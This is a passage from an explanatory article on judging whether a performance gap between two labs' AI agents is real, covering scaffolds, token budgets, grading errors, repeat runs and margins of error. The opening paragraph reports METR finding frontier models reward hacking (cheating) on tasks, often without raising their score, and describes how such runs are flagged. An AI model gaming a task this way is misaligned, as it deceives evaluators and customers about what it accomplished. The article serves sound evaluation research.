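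A suspiciously high score is the clearest sign of cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR looked for such scores on research-style tasks and read the runs behind them. Where it found cheating, it read every run of that task and found many more attempts, most of which had not raised the score. Looking for high scores doesn't work for pass/fail tasks, where an honest success and a successful cheat get the same mark. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them.

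### Flaws in the test and properties of the product

These causes can distort only the measurement or also affect a customer, depending on how the customer's situation compares with the test.

| Cause | A distortion if | A property of the product if |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in training | The customer's work is unlike the test | The customer's work is much like the test |
| Prompt or edit format | The customer will use a different scaffold | The customer will use the same scaffold |
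| Connection to the model | The tester's provider made errors | The customer will use the same service |
| Token, time or memory limits | The limits are tighter than the customer's | The customer has the same limits |
| Refusals | The tester's account has stricter filters | The customer has the same filters |
| Grading | The grader rejects good work or accepts bad work | The customer needs answers in exactly that form |
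| Cheating | Testers count it as success | The model also cheats on the customer's work |

Even a gap caused by a real property of the product may not appear in other work. If lab B's agent refuses biology tasks, a biologist should expect the same refusals, so any comparison made for that biologist should count those failures. A programmer who wants to speed up a training run may never encounter a refusal, so the failures are almost no help in choosing an agent for that work.

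## How can one test whether a particular gap is broad?

A tester can investigate a large gap with six checks. The table lists them roughly in order of effort, from reading existing logs to writing new tasks.

| Check | If the gap shrinks | If the gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Read the failed runs | Crashes, refusals or grading errors caused part of it | Those faults are not the cause |
| Repeat the runs | Part of it was luck | Luck between runs is not the cause |
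| Equalise the budgets | One agent was running out of tokens or time | The limits are not the cause |
| Swap the scaffolds | The scaffolds caused part of it | The models themselves differ on these tasks |
| Add tasks of the same kind | The first tasks happened to suit one model, or it had trained on them | The gap covers this kind of work |
| Add tasks of other kinds | The lead is specific to one kind of work | The gap is broad |

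Starting with the easiest checks can make the harder ones unnecessary. For example, if most of lab B's failures are refusals, nobody needs to write new tasks to learn why B is behind.

### Reading, repeating and changing the budget

The most useful runs to read are those on tasks where one agent did unexpectedly badly. When METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, it looked for tasks on which the labs' scaffolds did much worse. In some of those runs, the answer was right but the scoring code had rejected it for extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them.

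Finding a fault in a failed run doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had hit an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. Some of those agents would have failed anyway. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend first checking how often the same fault occurs in successful runs.

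They tried this kind of reading on τ-Bench Airline, a customer service benchmark with 50 tasks. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged the runs without seeing their grades, and the researchers checked each task. Half the tasks had errors, such as a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy. The benchmark measures how reliably an agent succeeds five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average for 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the agents had averaged under 2% on the faulty tasks.

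Correcting a benchmark can also widen a gap. If two agents both failed all 25 faulty tasks, removing those tasks would double the difference between their scores.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that closely reading a small set of logs is more useful than paying for extra runs. Reading logs costs less because a judge model reads each log only a few times, while an agent calls its model at every step. Repeat runs are still needed to measure how much results vary by chance.

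METR checks the effect of token budgets without new runs by calculating the score each agent would have had at a lower limit, counting every run still unfinished at that point as a failure. If lab B's score is still climbing at the actual limit while lab A's has levelled off, a larger budget might narrow the gap. Confirming this would require rerunning the test with a larger budget, since a larger budget made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

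A tester who wants to compare both agents at their best has to try each model at more than one reasoning setting, because the highest may not be the most accurate. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, more reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it.

### Three ways to compare scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts two designs for comparing models. In a locked design, every model runs in one specified scaffold, and in a factorial design, every model runs in every scaffold. Testers who want to know how capable a model could be often use a third design, which gives each model the best of several scaffolds.

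| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One locked scaffold | Which model does better in this scaffold? | The scaffold may suit one lab's model |
| Factorial | Does the lead depend on the scaffold? | The number of runs multiplies |
| Best of several for each model | How well can each model do in a good scaffold? | Trying more scaffolds raises the best score by luck |

Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the limits of current ability. But a scaffold that neither lab built can still favour one lab's models. METR developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, although it considers Triframe suited to reasoning models in general. Triframe seemed to work better than ReAct for GPT-5, while ReAct seemed to work better for Claude Opus 4.5.

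Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar split on Online Mind2Web, where Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A tester who used BrowserUse for every model would have unintentionally favoured Anthropic. Choosing the scaffold before seeing any results at least prevents a tester from picking one because a favoured lab leads with it.

A factorial design can reveal this kind of bias. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold kept the whole conversation and never retried a failed tool. The improved one condensed old text and retried failed tools. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

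| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

Each model leads in one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each pair of models changed order between each pair of scaffolds, and found reversals in six of nine comparisons, the most possible with three scaffolds. But if the models were equally good and chance set their order, the average would be 4.5 reversals. The widest gap between models in any scaffold is 5 points, little more than one standard error with 100 tasks, so the reversals are weak evidence that the scaffolds suit different models.

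Scaffolds also accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models did. The design made a high ratio likely because Zhang and colleagues picked three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere.

The experiment cost $216, or about 12 cents per attempt. Other benchmarks cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. The smallest grid that Zhang and colleagues consider valid has two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, computing environment, grading and stopping rules held constant. To compare two labs, the obvious choice is to run each lab's model in both labs' native scaffolds.

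Picking the best scaffold for each model introduces a different bias. Suppose three scaffolds suit a model equally well, but luck moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the three scores will be about 4 points too high on average. If lab A's model gets all three scaffolds and lab B's gets only one, lab A's model gains an average advantage of about 4 points from luck alone. To avoid this, evaluators can try the same number of scaffolds for each model, choose the best on one set of tasks, and measure its score on another. Epoch AI points out that a scaffold can be tuned to the test itself, and using separate tasks also limits that danger.

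### Splitting the 25-point gap

Suppose a tester has completed the first three checks on lab A's and lab B's agents. The failed runs contained no obvious faults, five attempts at each of the 40 tasks left the scores at 60% and 35%, and larger budgets made no difference. The tester now runs both models in a neutral scaffold, again with five attempts per task. Model A succeeds in 100 of 200 attempts (50%) and model B in 84 (42%). The original gap then splits into three parts:

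25 = 8 (A's lead in the shared scaffold) + 10 (A's gain from its native scaffold) + 7 (B's loss in its own)

So 17 of the 25 points depend on the scaffolds. If each model uses whichever of the two scaffolds suits it better, A scores 60% and B scores 42%, a gap of 18 points. The same two models are therefore 8, 18 or 25 points apart, depending on the design.

Running model B in lab A's scaffold would help show whether A's 10-point gain comes from the scaffold itself or only from its pairing with A's model. If the gain comes from the scaffold itself, B should rise to about 52%.

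Even the 8-point lead in the shared scaffold may not be real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two independent samples. With one attempt at each of 40 tasks, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × sqrt(0.50 × 0.50 / 40 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 40) = 0.22, or 22 points

A's true lead could then be anything from -14 to 30 points, so the tester couldn't distinguish it from zero.

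That formula treats the two models as if they had faced different tasks. Since they faced the same ones, the tester can subtract B's result from A's on each task and measure how much those differences vary:

variance of (A - B) = variance of A + variance of B - 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive if both models tend to succeed on the same tasks. A correlation of 0.5 between their results halves the variance of the difference, which reduces the margin of error from 22 points to 15. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired margin is usually about as wide as the margin on one model's own score, which here is also about 15 points.

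Averaging several attempts narrows the margin further, because Wang found that random variation between runs usually contributes more to the paired variance than differences between tasks do. The last two rows below assume it contributes two-thirds of that variance.

| Comparison on 40 tasks | 95% margin on the 8-point lead |
|---|---|
| Independent samples, one attempt | 22 points |
| Paired by task, one attempt | 15 points |
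| Paired by task, five attempts | 11 points |
| Paired by task, unlimited attempts | 9 points |

Even with unlimited attempts, the 8-point gap would not be statistically distinguishable from zero. The real margins of error are probably even wider. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that intervals of this type, which assume that average scores follow a bell curve, miss the true value too often on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

 

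The same methods work well with thousands of tasks, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), but research-style benchmarks seldom have that many.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when a benchmark is too small to detect the gap in question, failing to separate the models is not evidence that they are equal. With five paired attempts, A's model could be anywhere from 3 points behind to 19 ahead. The 10 and 7 points attributed to the scaffolds also have margins of error, so the split is a best estimate.

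### Adding tasks

Running more tasks of the same kind would settle whether the 8-point lead is real. With 160 tasks instead of 40, the margin of error for five paired attempts would halve to about 5 points.

The new tasks need to match the old ones closely, which is hard to arrange. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Both agents should attempt both sets, so that a change in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in the gap.

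One can test breadth directly by comparing the agents on other kinds of tasks, chosen before seeing any results. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, did this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's own report had shown V4 competing with leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI included benchmarks missing from that report and found that V4 did worse than American models on some tests of reasoning and agent work, including abstract puzzles, a private software engineering test and a cybersecurity test.

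A tester could compare the two labs' agents on tasks similar to the original one, then on progressively less similar tasks. If the first benchmark was about choosing experiments, the next could be about reproducing papers, followed by software repair and then legal or medical work. A lead that shrinks as the tasks become less similar comes from a narrower strength than one that persists. Using the same scaffold throughout, where the tasks allow it, prevents scaffold changes from distorting the comparison.

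### The gap that general ability predicts

Other testers have often run both models on many benchmarks already, and a general scale such as the ECI summarises those results. The tester can use it to predict each model's score on the benchmark in question, then calculate

remainder = observed gap - gap predicted from general ability

The general scores should exclude the benchmark in question, since otherwise the gap would help predict itself. If the scale doesn't cover that benchmark, the tester can run other models on the benchmark and fit a curve relating their scores to their general ability.

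The remainder can be compared with the prediction errors that Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted 38 models' scores on six question-and-answer benchmarks from measures of general ability, testing the predictions on models released after those used for fitting. The typical error was about 7 points when they predicted from the first principal component of the other benchmarks, and 8 when they used LMArena ratings. If two models' errors are independent, the typical error in the predicted gap is √2 × 7, or about 10 points. Agent benchmarks may well be harder to predict.

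If lab A's model is one ECI point ahead of lab B's, its predicted lead is 2 to 5 points. The 8-point lead in the shared scaffold then leaves 3 to 6 points unexplained, which is unremarkable. The original 25-point gap would leave 20 to 23 points unexplained, about twice the typical error. That would look like a special strength of A's model, even though 17 of the 25 points depend on the scaffolds.

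The curve also has to come from agents that received similar elicitation, which is the effort to bring out what a trained model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists techniques that include better prompts, extra tools, scaffolds, and choosing the best of several answers. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecasts used only results from their own simple scaffold, while the high ones added the best scores on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

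| Forecast, made in early 2025 | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Date of reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Date of reaching 90% on Cybench | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two forecasts for the same month are 33 points apart, which is more than the gap between lab A and lab B. A tester who compared a highly tuned agent with the low-effort forecast could therefore find a remainder of about 33 points even if the model had no special strength. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the difference between forecasts is smaller on Cybench because developers had put much less work into raising scores there.

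If a gap is much larger than the models' general ability predicts, and it persists when both use the same scaffold and are tested on many more tasks, it is evidence of a real but specific advantage. Suppose A's model still led by 25 points under those conditions, but the two models were only one point apart on ECI, a measure of general ability. A's model should then lead on closely related work, but the best forecast for its lead on unrelated benchmarks would still be only 2 to 5 points. If general ability explained the 25-point lead instead, A's model should lead on most other work too.
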